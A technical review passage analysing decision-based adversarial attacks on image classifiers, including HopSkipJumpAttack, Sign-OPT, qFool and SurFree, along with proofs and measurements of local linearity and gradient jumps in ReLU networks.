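More rounds reduce only the first term. Liu and colleagues give d = 3,072 and Q = 200 as a typical setting, which makes the second term 217 before multiplying by its unstated constant. Reducing that to 1 would take d², or about 9.4 million, probes per round. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee convergence for the attack as people run it.

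This floor may result from a weakness in the proof. Ma and colleagues analyse a version of Sign-OPT with orthogonal probes and find an expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients of about 0.80√(Q/d), the same as for HopSkipJumpAttack's probes on a flat boundary. For Q = 200 that is 0.20. If λ is smooth, a short enough step in any direction with a positive cosine still reduces λ.

Later work keeps the ray formulation and tries to improve the direction. Ma and colleagues add gradients from substitute networks to the random probes and report that their attack needs fewer queries than 11 earlier methods. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) adds momentum by estimating the gradient at a combination of the current direction and a running record of earlier updates.

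A convergence theorem doesn't predict which attack works best. Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJumpAttack with Opt and Boundary Attack, which walks randomly near the boundary and has no convergence guarantee. The table gives median Euclidean distances for their ResNets.

| Data and goal | Queries | HopSkipJumpAttack | Boundary Attack | Opt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 1,000 | 0.56 | 2.78 | 2.07 |
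| | 20,000 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 1,000 | 2.53 | 7.83 | 8.21 |
| | 20,000 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 1.06 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 1,000 | 9.75 | 36.86 | 33.60 |
| | 20,000 | 0.84 | 2.71 | 5.26 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 1,000 | 71.99 | 87.49 | 84.38 |
| | 20,000 | 10.95 | 40.92 | 53.78 |

After 20,000 queries, Boundary Attack had found closer adversarial examples than Opt in all four settings. The Opt paper found the reverse for untargeted attacks with larger query budgets. On CIFAR-10, Opt reached an average distance of 0.145 after about 134,000 queries, while Boundary Attack reached 0.150 after 220,000. Sign-OPT needed a fifth to a tenth as many queries as Opt. In the Sign-OPT paper, HopSkipJumpAttack was slightly faster at first, but Sign-OPT eventually reached slightly smaller perturbations.

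### Attacks that assume a plane

Some attacks assume a flat boundary from the start and don't use smoothness constants. One example is qFool, presented in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019). It adds random noise to the original image until the label changes, estimates the normal at the boundary point it finds, and then searches from the original image in that direction. This works if the estimated normal is close to the normal at the boundary point nearest the original image.

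Let r be the distance from the original image to the boundary. With d = 3,072, noise typically reaches a flat boundary about 55r away, so R must be at least 110r to guarantee that the two normals differ by at most 30 degrees. An error of 30 degrees makes the perturbation only 15 per cent longer on a flat boundary. Using few labels causes a larger error. A direction estimated from 100 probes, with a cosine of 0.14, makes the perturbation about seven times too long. qFool reduces both errors by repeating the process from the last adversarial image, which is closer to the original.

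For targeted attacks, the qFool paper drops the flatness assumption because the original and target images can be too far apart. The attack instead moves along the boundary until the normal is parallel to the line from the current point to the original image, which is also the stationary condition in HopSkipJumpAttack.

*SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2021) describes an attack that does not estimate the normal. The attack picks a random two-dimensional plane through the original image and the current boundary point. If the boundary is a hyperplane, it cuts this plane in a straight line. The point on that line nearest to the original image lies on the circle whose diameter joins the original image to the current boundary point, because the lines from the nearest point to those two points meet at a right angle. The attacker therefore needs to search only this circle, trying a few angles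 on both sides and then refining the best one by binary search.

If the boundary is a hyperplane, going through d − 1 perpendicular directions in this way reaches the nearest point, at distance r. From a random start, the distance after k directions is about r√(d/(k + 1)). For d = 3,072, it falls from 55r to 5.5r after 100 directions and to 1.75r after 1,000, so most of the progress comes early. For a smooth, convex boundary, Maho and colleagues claim only that the attack converges to a local minimum, after several passes through the directions.

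They also tested a version that corrects for curvature by fitting a parabola through three boundary points. On MNIST handwritten digits, the extra queries slowed the attack, and they concluded that the hyperplane assumption was good enough for rapid early progress. This is evidence that the assumption is useful, but not that it is true, because the binary search checks each new point and a curved boundary only makes the attack use more queries.

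On 350 ImageNet photographs, SurFree reduced the perturbation's length to below 10 within 500 queries for 44 per cent of images, compared with 32 per cent for QEBA and 13 per cent for HopSkipJumpAttack. After 10,000 queries, QEBA had the smallest average perturbation, 2.09, compared with 2.72 for SurFree. Maho and colleagues noticed that QEBA's adversarial images often kept the label of the random starting image and sometimes settled in a local minimum far from the best solution.

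### Searching over sign patterns

RayS and similar attacks consider only directions in which every coordinate is +1 or −1. On a flat boundary this search is simple. If f is linear with margin m at x*, the ray distance along a sign pattern s, measured by the largest change to any pixel, is

m/(−∇f·s).

Each coordinate contributes separately to the denominator, so its best sign doesn't depend on the signs of the others. The best pattern is the negative of the gradient's signs, which is the direction the fast gradient sign method uses. If the attacker flips a block of pixels at once, gains from some pixels can cancel losses from others. On a curved boundary, the best sign for one pixel can also depend on the signs of the others.

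Liu and colleagues use this connection to justify their January 2026 attack, DPAttack. In Theorem 1, which assumes nothing about the boundary, they claim that for any unit vector and any target cosine below 1, enough random sign patterns will almost certainly include one that reaches the target.

The theorem can't be right as stated. If the unit vector has only one nonzero coordinate, its cosine with every sign pattern is exactly ±1/√d, or ±0.018 for d = 3,072, however many patterns the attacker draws. The largest possible cosine is the sum of the vector's absolute coordinates divided by √d, which is about 0.80 for a gradient with normally distributed coordinates. The theorem therefore requires a gradient spread over many pixels and a target cosine below that limit.

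Even then, the theorem guarantees only that a good pattern is among those drawn. To recognise it from labels, the attacker compares ray distances, but a shorter ray reliably means a higher cosine only if the boundary is close to flat. For the block-by-block search, Theorem 2 relates the quality of the final pattern to errors in choosing blocks. It measures a block's influence as the sum of the absolute partial derivatives at the current boundary point. Lemma 2 then assumes a locally linear boundary, with affine logits and two dominant classes, which in effect sets L to zero in the relevant region.

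### Success without a smooth boundary

Chen and colleagues also attacked defended digit classifiers, some of which violate their assumptions. The success rates below count only perturbations that change each pixel by at most 0.3, or that have a Euclidean length of at most 3, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Classifier | Limit | Queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 0.3 per pixel | 1,000 | 86% |
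| | 0.3 per pixel | 50,000 | 99% |
| | length 3 | 2,000 | 91% |
| Region-based classification | 0.3 per pixel | 2,000 | 82% |
| | length 3 | 2,000 | 93% |
| Adversarial training | 0.3 per pixel | 50,000 | 11% |
| Random forest, pixel threshold 0.1 | length 3 | 1,000 | about 96% |
| Random forest, pixel threshold 0.5 | length 3 | 25,000 | 99% |

Defensive distillation trains a second network on the first one's probabilities, which can make the gradients too small for an attacker to use. This is a weak test of the geometric assumptions, because flattening the probabilities doesn't make the boundary rougher.

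Region-based classification labels an input by majority vote over random points near it, so the same image can receive different labels when it is close to the boundary. HopSkipJumpAttack became unstable near the boundary until the researchers made its binary search less precise.

The random forests violate the smoothness assumptions. Each is a set of decision trees that receives only black or white pixels, so its scores are constant between jumps. Opt also succeeded against gradient-boosted trees, with an average perturbation of 0.55 on digits after about 32,000 queries.

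These results show that an attack can succeed without smoothness. They don't contradict the theorem, which proves that its assumptions are sufficient for the angle to approach zero when the attack uses true gradients. The experiments also don't measure whether the angle approaches zero, because an attack succeeds as soon as it finds any misclassified image within the limit, even one that isn't at a stationary point.

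HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded much less often against the adversarially trained network, but a white-box attack did no better, with a success rate of 7.4 per cent. HopSkipJumpAttack's low success rate is therefore probably due to the boundary being farther away rather than too rough for the attack to follow.

The forest's boundary still has local structure that the attack can use, because each of its flat faces is perpendicular to one pixel's axis, as with rounded inputs. If the current image lies on the face for pixel i, a step along the normal changes only that pixel. Moving back towards the original image then shrinks the whole perturbation until pixel i returns to its threshold or another pixel needed for the attack reaches its own. This reduces every unnecessary change to the other pixels, which would explain why the attack keeps improving on a boundary with corners, as long as it spends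 most rounds on the faces between them.

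## What happens in ReLU networks, which have no bounded second derivative?

A ReLU network is smoother than a random forest but less smooth than the classifiers that the attack theorems assume. Its scores are continuous and have a gradient at almost every input, but the gradient is constant within each region of inputs and jumps from one region to the next.

### Linear inside every activation region

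Let z be the weighted sum of a ReLU unit's inputs plus its constant. The unit is on if z is positive and off otherwise. If we know which units are on at an input x, we can replace every ReLU by a multiplication by 1 or 0. With two hidden layers, the scores are

F(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

where the W's and b's are the network's weights and constants, and the diagonal matrices D₁ and D₂ have a 1 for each unit that is on. Multiplying this out gives F(x) = Vx + a, and the same V and a apply to every input with the same pattern of on and off units. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, call the set of these inputs an activation region.

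Until some unit switches, each z is a linear function of x plus a constant, so z keeps its sign only while x stays on one side of a plane. An activation region is therefore a convex polytope with at most as many walls as the network has hidden units, as *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) shows. Max-pooling, which passes on the largest of a group of values, adds walls where a different value becomes the largest. Within each region, the margin f has kinks where the runner-up class changes and is linear between them.

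The Hessian of f is zero inside each region, but the gradient jumps across the walls between regions and where the runner-up class changes, so no finite L exists there. The Lipschitz constant K is still finite because there are finitely many regions, and it equals the largest gradient norm among them.

A ReLU network's boundary can bend even though the network's Hessian is zero wherever it exists. For example, on any bounded interval, a ReLU network can exactly represent a boundary made of straight segments that join points on the parabola x₂ = x₁²/2 at a horizontal spacing of 0.01. This boundary never differs from the parabola by more than 0.0000125, yet the curvature formula PHP/g gives zero everywhere except at the corners, where it doesn't apply. An analyst therefore can't learn anything about how a ReLU network's boundary bends by differentiating the network twice.

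### A corner looks the same at every scale

One hidden unit is enough to make a corner:

f(x) = x₂ − a·x₁ + 2a·ReLU(x₁) = x₂ + a|x₁|, with a > 0.

The gradient is (a, 1) to the right of the vertical axis and (−a, 1) to the left. The boundary is an upside-down V with its tip at the origin, and the correct class lies above it.

If we linearise f just to the right of the origin, a step of length δ to the left gives an error of 2aδ. As at the corner between two rival classes, this error shrinks in proportion to δ rather than δ². On a circle around the origin, the linear prediction mislabels a fraction arctan(a)/π of the points, which is 25 per cent for a = 1 and 3 per cent for a = 0.1. This fraction is the same for every radius, whereas for the smooth parabola it fell from 14 to 1.6 per cent when the radius shrank from 1 to 0.1.

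A label-only attacker at the origin gets the same labels at every probe radius δ, because f(δu) = δf(u). Directions that mirror each other across the vertical axis have the same label, so their horizontal parts cancel and the expected estimate points straight up. The normals of the two facets point along (a, 1) and (−a, 1), so the expected estimate differs from each by an angle of arctan(a), which is 45 degrees for a = 1. Using a smaller δ or more probes doesn't reduce this error.

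But the estimate is still useful for an attack. Moving straight down lowers f at a rate of 1 on both sides of the corner. For a = 1, the estimate's cosine with each normal is 0.71, far above the 0.14 that 100 probes give on a flat boundary with d = 3,072.

A boundary point is also unlikely to lie exactly on a corner. If the nearest wall is a distance t away, every probe shorter than t stays in the same region and gets the label the plane predicts. Much longer probes usually stay there too, because a random probe of length δ moves only about δ/√d towards any particular wall. With d = 3,072, only about 2 per cent of probes of length 28t would cross the nearest wall.

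The tangent balls shrink as the point approaches the tip. At a distance s from the tip, measured along a facet, the largest tangent ball on the rival's side has radius s/a. So although the V as a whole has zero reach, for a = 0.1 a ball of radius 10s fits at each point away from the tip.

### Adding up the gradient jumps

For a piecewise linear function we can replace Taylor's bound by an exact formula. Let x lie inside an activation region, and suppose that the straight step from x to x + v crosses kinks at fractions t₁ < t₂ < … of its length. Let J_k be the change in the gradient at the k-th kink. If several units switch at the same point, J_k is their combined change. Then

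f(x + v) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·v = Σ (1 − t_k) J_k·v.

The reason is that after the k-th kink the gradient is ∇f(x) + J₁ + … + J_k, so each jump affects only the rest of the step. Let s_k = (1 − t_k)‖v‖ be the distance travelled past the k-th kink. The error is then at most

Σ ‖J_k‖ s_k.

If the step stays in the activation region, the sum is empty, so the error is zero. For the wedge, a step of length δ straight left from a distance t to the right of the wall has one jump of length 2a, so its error is 2a(δ − t).

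With many kinks, the sum can behave like Taylor's bound. A horizontal step of 0.1 from the middle of one of the parabola's straight segments crosses ten kinks, each with a jump of 0.01. The distances past them add up to 0.5, so the error is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which equals (L/2)δ² for the smooth parabola with L = 1. A step of 0.004 crosses no kinks and has no error. At distances much longer than the spacing between kinks, the total jump per unit of distance therefore takes the place of L. The error in this example is the largest possible because all ten jumps have the same direction. If their signs were random, they would partly cancel, and the error would grow roughly like δ^1.5.

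### The boundary bends where a unit switches

When a single unit switches, ∇f jumps by J = ±q∇z, where q is the rate at which f changes with the unit's output. J is perpendicular to the wall z = 0 because ∇z is. If the wall crosses the decision boundary at an angle and q isn't zero, J isn't parallel to ∇f, so the boundary turns at the wall. If ‖J‖ < g, it turns by at most arcsin(‖J‖/g). The boundary can turn only at walls and where the runner-up changes.

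Cryptanalysts who try to reconstruct a network's weights from its predicted labels depend on this geometry. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) describe the boundary as flat within each region and typically changing direction where it enters the next. Their method uses only the boundary's shape, so, as they note, it can't recover a unit that doesn't affect that shape. They demonstrated it on a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden units in four layers.

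Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, give a more direct check. The flat patches on either side of a bend have the same active units except for one. With the right scaling, the patches' normals differ by a multiple of that unit's weight vector, so two bends caused by the same unit should share this direction.

On a network of the same size, Chen, Tang and colleagues took two normals from each of two bends and expressed them in terms of the inputs to the unit's layer. They then measured how close the four vectors were to linear dependence using the smallest singular value, which is zero for exact dependence. It was below 10⁻⁸ when the same unit caused both bends and close to 1 for other pairs. This is strong evidence that the bends come from individual units, but the analysis assumes high-precision arithmetic and inputs that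 can take any real value. A classifier that receives rounded images has a different boundary at this scale.

Some units contribute kinks that an attacker is unlikely to encounter. The 2025 paper *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* examines units that are almost always on and finds that observing one of them switch off becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. Such a unit acts as a linear unit nearly everywhere, so the number of hidden units can overstate the number of kinks that matter.

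### Measuring non-linearity at a finite distance

The local linearity error of f at x is the largest error of the linear approximation within a distance δ:

E(δ) = max over ‖v‖ ≤ δ of |f(x + v) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·v|.

A local linear approximation can be justified without second derivatives. Let E(δ) be its error at distance δ from the input. If f is L-smooth, E(δ) is at most (L/2)δ². In a ReLU network, E(δ) is zero until δ reaches the nearest kink, where the gradient jumps. Beyond that point, the sum of the gradient jumps limits how fast E(δ) can grow.

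Many of the earlier arguments used L only to limit this error, so they also work with E(δ). If |f(x) + ∇f(x)·v| is greater than E(δ) for a step v no longer than δ, the plane predicts the right label at x + v. For a label-only attacker at a boundary point, only probes with

|cos θ| ≤ w, where w = E(δ)/(gδ),

can have a misleading label. The previous value, Lδ/(2g), is the special case for a smooth margin. To guarantee an accurate direction, w has to be well below 1/√d, which for d = 3,072 means that E(δ) must be well below 2 per cent of gδ.

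Like the guarantee based on L, this one can be very pessimistic. Very close to the wedge's corner, w is about 2a. For a = 0.001 and d = 3,072, the guarantee allows the expected estimate to be off by about 5 degrees, but the true error is 0.06 degrees.

The bounds on the distance r from an input x to the boundary change in the same way. If m is the margin at x, then r is at least the t at which gt + E(t) reaches m, and at most any t for which gt − E(t) ≥ m. If E is zero out to the distance m/g, both bounds equal m/g and the linear estimate is exact.

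Croce and colleagues prove the corresponding result for several classes. They compute the distances from the input to the nearest wall of its activation region and to the nearest plane that separates the predicted class from another class. If the plane is at least as close as the wall, the distance to the plane is the true distance to the decision boundary. Otherwise, the distance to the wall is a certified lower bound, since a smaller change to the input neither leaves the region nor reaches a plane.

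### How far away is the nearest kink?

The distance from x to the wall of its activation region is

min over hidden units of |z(x)|/‖∇z(x)‖.

This is DeepFool's formula applied to each unit instead of the margin. It is exact here because every z is linear until the first unit switches. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, measured this distance for small fully connected networks trained on MNIST digits. For a network with N hidden units, the average was between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, with little difference between random points, training images and test images. They also counted regions along lines through the origin and a training image. The count was close to N before training and stayed within a small factor of N, even though a deep network can in principle have exponentially many regions along a line. They prove the scaling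 with N only for networks with random weights.

In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) found that the median distance from a test image to the nearest wall of its linear region was 0.0006 for a four-layer digit network. The largest distance among 10,000 test images was 0.0091, and no two of the images lay in the same linear region. They also measured how much any single pixel could change before the image crossed a wall, and the median limit was 0.0053. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one grey level is 0.0039, so changing any one pixel of a typical image by one level would not cross a wall. Walls closer than the single-pixel limit can be reached only by changing many pixels at once.

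These distances are much shorter than those an attacker has to cover. Croce and colleagues attacked an ordinary digit network with one hidden layer, using perturbations of length up to 0.3, which is 500 times Lee's median distance to a wall. Fewer than 10 per cent of the images ended up with a wrong label. The condition that makes the linear estimate exact almost never held for networks with ordinary training. It held for at most 0.02 per cent of MNIST images, 0.37 per cent of clothing images and 1.12 per cent of traffic signs, and for none of the images on the convolutional networks.

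The linear estimates may still have been accurate when the condition fails, because a single kink that is too close violates it, however small the jump in gradient. In the parabola made of straight segments, shrinking the spacing makes the regions arbitrarily narrow, but the linearisation error at a fixed distance approaches that of the smooth parabola. To judge a planar approximation, an analyst needs to know the size of the gradient jumps as well as the distance to them.

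A region can also be narrow in one direction and unbounded in others. The first layer of Carlini and colleagues' network has 256 units and receives 3,072 inputs, so at least 2,816 independent directions leave all of these units unchanged. Moving an input along these directions keeps it in the same region and doesn't change the scores.

Random probes therefore cross far fewer walls than you would expect from the distance to the nearest one. Suppose there are about N walls per unit of distance around a point, consistent with Hanin and Rolnick's measurements. A random probe of length δ then crosses about 0.4Nδ/√d of them. With N = 100,000, d = 3,072 and HopSkipJumpAttack's probe radius of 0.00018, the probe is roughly 18 times as long as the distance to the nearest wall, but only about one probe in eight crosses any wall. This estimate extrapolates from small networks trained on digits to a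 much larger one, so it is only a rough guide to the scale.

Lee and colleagues judged that finding the exact distance would take too much computation for a residual network with 299 by 299 pixel photographs as inputs. They instead compared the gradient at each photograph with gradients elsewhere in a small cube around it, adding up the absolute changes in the gradient's coordinates. The median total was 777 for random points in the cube and 1,118 for points found by searching for the largest change, so the median for random points was about 70% of the median for the worst points found. We can't work out how far the gradient's direction turned from these totals without knowing the original gradient's length.

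### Kinks may gather near the boundary

These distances are all measured from data or random points, but the attack theorems depend on how the network behaves at the decision boundary. Patel and Montúfar define the density of kinks near the data as an average over small random shifts in the units' constants. A unit adds to this density if its z is close to zero and changes quickly with the input. In a four-layer network trained on 1,000 digits, the density fell late in training as the network became more robust to attack. Patel and Montúfar cite earlier experiments by Humayun and colleagues in which trained networks became flat near the data and the kinks concentrated around the decision boundaries.

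If f is nearly constant around the inputs of each class, it must fall from positive to negative somewhere between them. Its gradient must grow and then shrink along the way, and in a ReLU network the gradient can change only at kinks. A large linear region around an image is therefore poor evidence that the boundary is flat, and may even mean that more of the bending happens near the boundary.

Training can also keep individual units from switching within a known distance. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) examined networks trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel and found that a significant fraction of the ReLU units provably never switched within that limit. Such units add nothing to the sum of gradient jumps. At larger limits, fewer units were provably stable, and in one network the number dropped abruptly just past the 0.1 used in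 training.

*Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) measures linear regions on two-dimensional toy data, where a fine grid of points can show them directly. An ordinary supervised classifier had more regions than three networks trained with other objectives, and its regions were the most elongated. In an elongated region, the distance to the nearest region boundary is a poor estimate of the distance in other directions, but we can't tell from two-dimensional data how strong this effect is for images.

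### Rounding off the corners

Corners also make certified distances less tight. In the wedge with a = 1, the point (0, 1) has a margin of 1 and is at distance 1 from the boundary, but the Lipschitz bound m/K certifies only 0.71 because K = √2. The bound is exact everywhere only if f is proportional to the distance from the boundary. Above the tip, the level curves of that distance are circular arcs, which a ReLU network can only approximate with straight pieces. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) shows that piecewise linear networks may need considerably more capacity to give tight Lipschitz certificates, a limitation other networks don't have in principle.

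A smooth activation function removes the corners. Softplus, for example, is

log(1 + e^(βz))/β,

which differs from ReLU by at most 0.69/β. Its slope rises gradually from 0 to 1, and its second derivative is at most β/4. A network with softplus units therefore has a finite L, but L can grow without limit as β increases and the units come closer to ReLUs.

If we set a = 1 and build the wedge's |x₁| from two softplus units, the result has L = β/2. The table compares its local linearity error at the rounded tip with the error of the sharp wedge. The sharp wedge has no gradient at its tip, so we measure its error from the horizontal plane.

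| Distance δ | Sharp wedge | Softplus wedge, β = 100 | Taylor's bound for the softplus wedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000025 | 0.000025 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0024 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.086 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 25 |

At distances well below 1/β, the rounding makes the plane much more accurate, and Taylor's bound is nearly exact. At longer distances, the rounded and original wedges are almost the same, but Taylor's bound is far too large. A finite L can therefore satisfy a theorem's assumptions without making the plane any more accurate at the distance an attacker uses.

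GELU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, has a second derivative of at most 0.80 in absolute value. ELU equals z for positive z and α(e^z − 1) otherwise. With α = 1, its slope is continuous with Lipschitz constant 1, although its second derivative jumps at zero. With any other α, the slope jumps at zero, so the network has kinks, as a ReLU network does. Averaging the scores over Gaussian noise in the input also gives a finite L, but it changes the classifier.

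L depends on the weights as well as the activation function, because the weights can sharpen any of these curves. If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by c > 0 and divide its outgoing weights by c, the network computes the same function. In a softplus network, the same change multiplies that unit's β by c, and in a GELU network it multiplies the unit's largest second derivative by c. A trained network with smooth activations can therefore have bends almost as sharp as a ReLU network's corners.

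## For which deep networks has local linearity been proved?

How sharply a network bends depends on its weights, so the architecture alone can't guarantee local linearity. Several theorems assume that the weights are independent random numbers, as they are before training. For some of these random networks, it follows that the gradient is almost constant out to the decision boundary and well beyond.

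The networks in these theorems have no bias terms and a single output, whose sign is the predicted label. Suppose the output at x is positive, so it equals the margin f(x).

### A random plane is close to every input

If f(x) = w·x, the decision boundary is a plane at distance ‖x‖·|cos θ| from x, where θ is the angle between w and x. When w points in a random direction in d dimensions, |cos θ| is typically about 1/√d, so a small change to x can flip the label. For d = 3,072, the median distance is 1.2 per cent of ‖x‖.

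Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extend this observation to functions that are nearly linear. A non-linear f also has a boundary close to x if

‖∇f(x + v) − ∇f(x)‖ ≪ g

for every step v up to a length of about f(x)/g. This condition takes the place of a finite L. It allows the gradient to jump, so a ReLU network can satisfy it, as long as the jumps add up to little over the distance to the boundary.

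### One hidden layer

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study a network with N hidden units:

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢψ(wᵢ·x).

Here ψ is the activation function and each aᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each wᵢ has d independent normal coordinates with variance 1/d, so its length is about 1. The input has length √d, or 55 for d = 3,072, which makes every wᵢ·x a standard normal variable. The argument has three steps:

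1. The output is of order one. The random signs cancel the cross terms in f(x)², so its average equals the average of ψ(X)² for a standard normal X. For ReLU this is 1/2, whatever N and d are.
2. The gradient norm has a positive lower limit. By the same calculation, g² averages ψ′(X)², which is also 1/2 for ReLU, so g is about 0.71. The linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, f(x)/g, is therefore of order 1, while the input's length is √d.
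3. The gradient changes little over a step of that length.

If ψ is smooth, the third step follows from the Hessian, (1/√N) Σ aᵢψ″(wᵢ·x)wᵢwᵢᵀ. Along one fixed unit vector u, each (wᵢ·u)² is about 1/d, and after the random signs cancel, the second derivative is also of order 1/d. In the worst direction, it is about √d times larger. So if N is at least of order d, L is of order 1/√d near x, apart from logarithmic factors. The ratio Lm/g², which must be at most 1/2 to guarantee that Newton's method converges, is then also of order 1/√d. The tangent-ball radius R = g/L is of order √d, comparable to the length of the input.

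### Few units switch

A ReLU network has no useful Hessian, so Bubeck and colleagues count the units that switch on or off between x and x + v. A unit switches if wᵢ·x and wᵢ·(x + v) have opposite signs. The number wᵢ·x has standard deviation 1, but a step of length t changes it by only about t/√d, so a unit can switch only if wᵢ·x was already close to zero. For a step perpendicular to x, the probability is

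p = arctan(t/√d)/π,

which is 0.6 per cent for t = 1 and d = 3,072. The paper's Lemma 9 gives a looser upper bound of 7 per cent.

When these pN units switch, the gradient changes by the sum of their vectors aᵢwᵢ/√N, some added and some removed. Because the signs are random, the sum has a length of only about √p. In this example that is 0.076, or 11 per cent of g, and the gradient turns by about 6 degrees. It turns much more over long distances, and at an input perpendicular to x it is at about 60 degrees to the gradient at x.

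The change √p grows like the square root of t, so over short distances it is much larger relative to the step than a finite L would allow. But the error in f stays small because jumps with random signs partly cancel. For a step of length 1 in a fixed direction, the linear prediction of f is typically off by about 0.001.

These figures apply to a step chosen without knowledge of the weights, whereas an attacker's step depends on them. Bubeck and colleagues therefore bound the change for all steps in a ball at once. They cover the ball with a fine grid and show that a large change is so unlikely at each grid point that it probably occurs at none of them. Between grid points, a ReLU network's gradient can still jump as units switch on or off, but at most 4d units switch there, and any 4d units contribute at most about √(d/N) to the gradient, up to logarithmic factors. The ReLU theorem therefore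 requires N to be at least of order d·log²d.

It also requires N to stay below about exp(d^0.24). For smooth activations, N can range from a constant to almost exponential in d. In both cases, a single gradient step of constant length flips the label with high probability, and the constant depends on the accepted probability of failure.

These results are about very large d. For d = 3,072, a million hidden units and steps up to length 1, the paper's Lemma 11 shows only that the gradient changes by at most about 66, which is more than ninety times g. Bubeck and colleagues tested realistic sizes experimentally. For each size, they generated 100 random networks, tried 100 inputs on each, and looked for the smallest multiple of the gradient, up to 20, that flipped the label. With one hidden layer and both d and N above 50, they always found such a multiple. Its average hardly varied with d or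 N, as the theory predicts. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved similarly, but needed larger d and N before every attempt succeeded.

### More layers and other widths

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, for ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Following the gradient continuously flips the label within a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, up to a logarithmic factor, with probability approaching 1 as d grows.

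The proof shows that the gradient norm stays above a positive constant in a ball around x whose radius is of order √(ln d), but not that the gradient is nearly constant. To switch off a unit whose input is at least c, a step must change that input by at least c. Within one layer the squared changes add up to at most order ln d, so at most order ln d of these units can switch off. Because each layer is much narrower than the one before, the units that stay on are enough to keep the gradient from vanishing. Following the gradient therefore lowers f below zero before the attacker leaves the ball, but the path may curve. The theorem assumes only that the width of the last hidden layer grows without limit, but the proof requires it to grow faster than ln d.

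Bartlett and colleagues allow layers to widen as well as shrink. They require only that the width of the narrowest layer, counting the input, exceed a certain power of the logarithm of the largest width. Their result also covers widths close to d, which the two earlier theorems did not. Under these conditions, one gradient step flips the label. The step's length is of order ‖x‖/√d, with a constant that grows exponentially with depth.

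In the proof, the change in the gradient is a sum with one term per hidden layer. Each term combines the units that switch in that layer with the weights below and above it. Narrow layers help the proof because, after a layer, the image of a ball of inputs has no more dimensions than the layer has units, so a smaller grid covers it. The theorem is even further from practical sizes than the one for a single hidden layer, because it assumes that the narrowest layer has at least (Cℓ·log d_max)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers and d_max the largest width. Even for ℓ = 1 and C = 1, this requires a width of about 10⁷⁸¹.

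*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removes the upper limit on width. That limit might have suggested that exponentially wide networks are more robust. The depth is fixed, and the widths only have to grow to infinity as d does. The activation function can be any non-constant continuous function whose derivative exists and is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial.

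Their proof needs no grid. Whether hidden unit i is on at x depends on the weights only through wᵢ·x. The component of wᵢ perpendicular to x is independent of wᵢ·x, so the proof treats these components as new random draws to calculate how f changes along the gradient. For one wide hidden layer of ReLU units, the change in f is the linear prediction multiplied by 1 − p. For a step of length 1, the prediction is therefore off by about 0.6 per cent. This error is larger than for a fixed direction because the step depends on the same weights as f.

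The theorem fixes the input's length at √d because the scale matters for general activations. For example, suppose each unit stays off until its input exceeds 1. If x is much shorter than √d, hardly any unit is close to switching on, and a small perturbation leaves the output unchanged. For ReLU the scale doesn't matter, since doubling x doubles f.

| Source | Networks | Widths | What the theorem or its proof shows |
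|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth | each layer a vanishing fraction of the last | gradient norm bounded below in a ball |
| Bubeck and colleagues | one hidden layer, smooth | from a constant to almost exponential in d | gradient nearly constant in a ball |
| Bubeck and colleagues | one hidden layer, ReLU | from order d·log²d to about exp(d^0.24) | gradient nearly constant in a ball |
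| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth | narrowest above a power of the widest's logarithm | gradient nearly constant in a ball |
| Montanari and Wu | general activations, fixed depth | any that grow without limit | f nearly linear along the gradient |

Montanari and Wu's result justifies a gradient step, but not the planar approximation in other directions that a label-only attack needs. Where the gradient is nearly constant throughout a ball, the plane is also accurate at the nearest boundary points, which lie inside the ball. For smooth units, L is of order 1/√d, so the condition δ ≪ g/(L√d) allows any probe radius well below 1. HopSkipJumpAttack's radius of D/d is far smaller. For ReLU units, the proven bound on the change in the gradient shrinks only like d^(−1/8), which is too slow to guarantee an accurate direction from labels, because that requires E(δ)/(gδ) to be well below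 1/√d.

### Curvature that grows with depth

These theorems keep the depth fixed while d grows. A very deep random ReLU network may have no decision boundary. If two inputs are at right angles, the cosine between their images is about 0.32 after one wide ReLU layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. Bartlett and colleagues prove that with at least d³ layers of a suitable equal width, the output is nearly the same for all inputs of the same length, with probability at least 0.9. All these inputs then get the same label. Montanari and Wu describe this example as having exponential depth, but d³ layers are enough.

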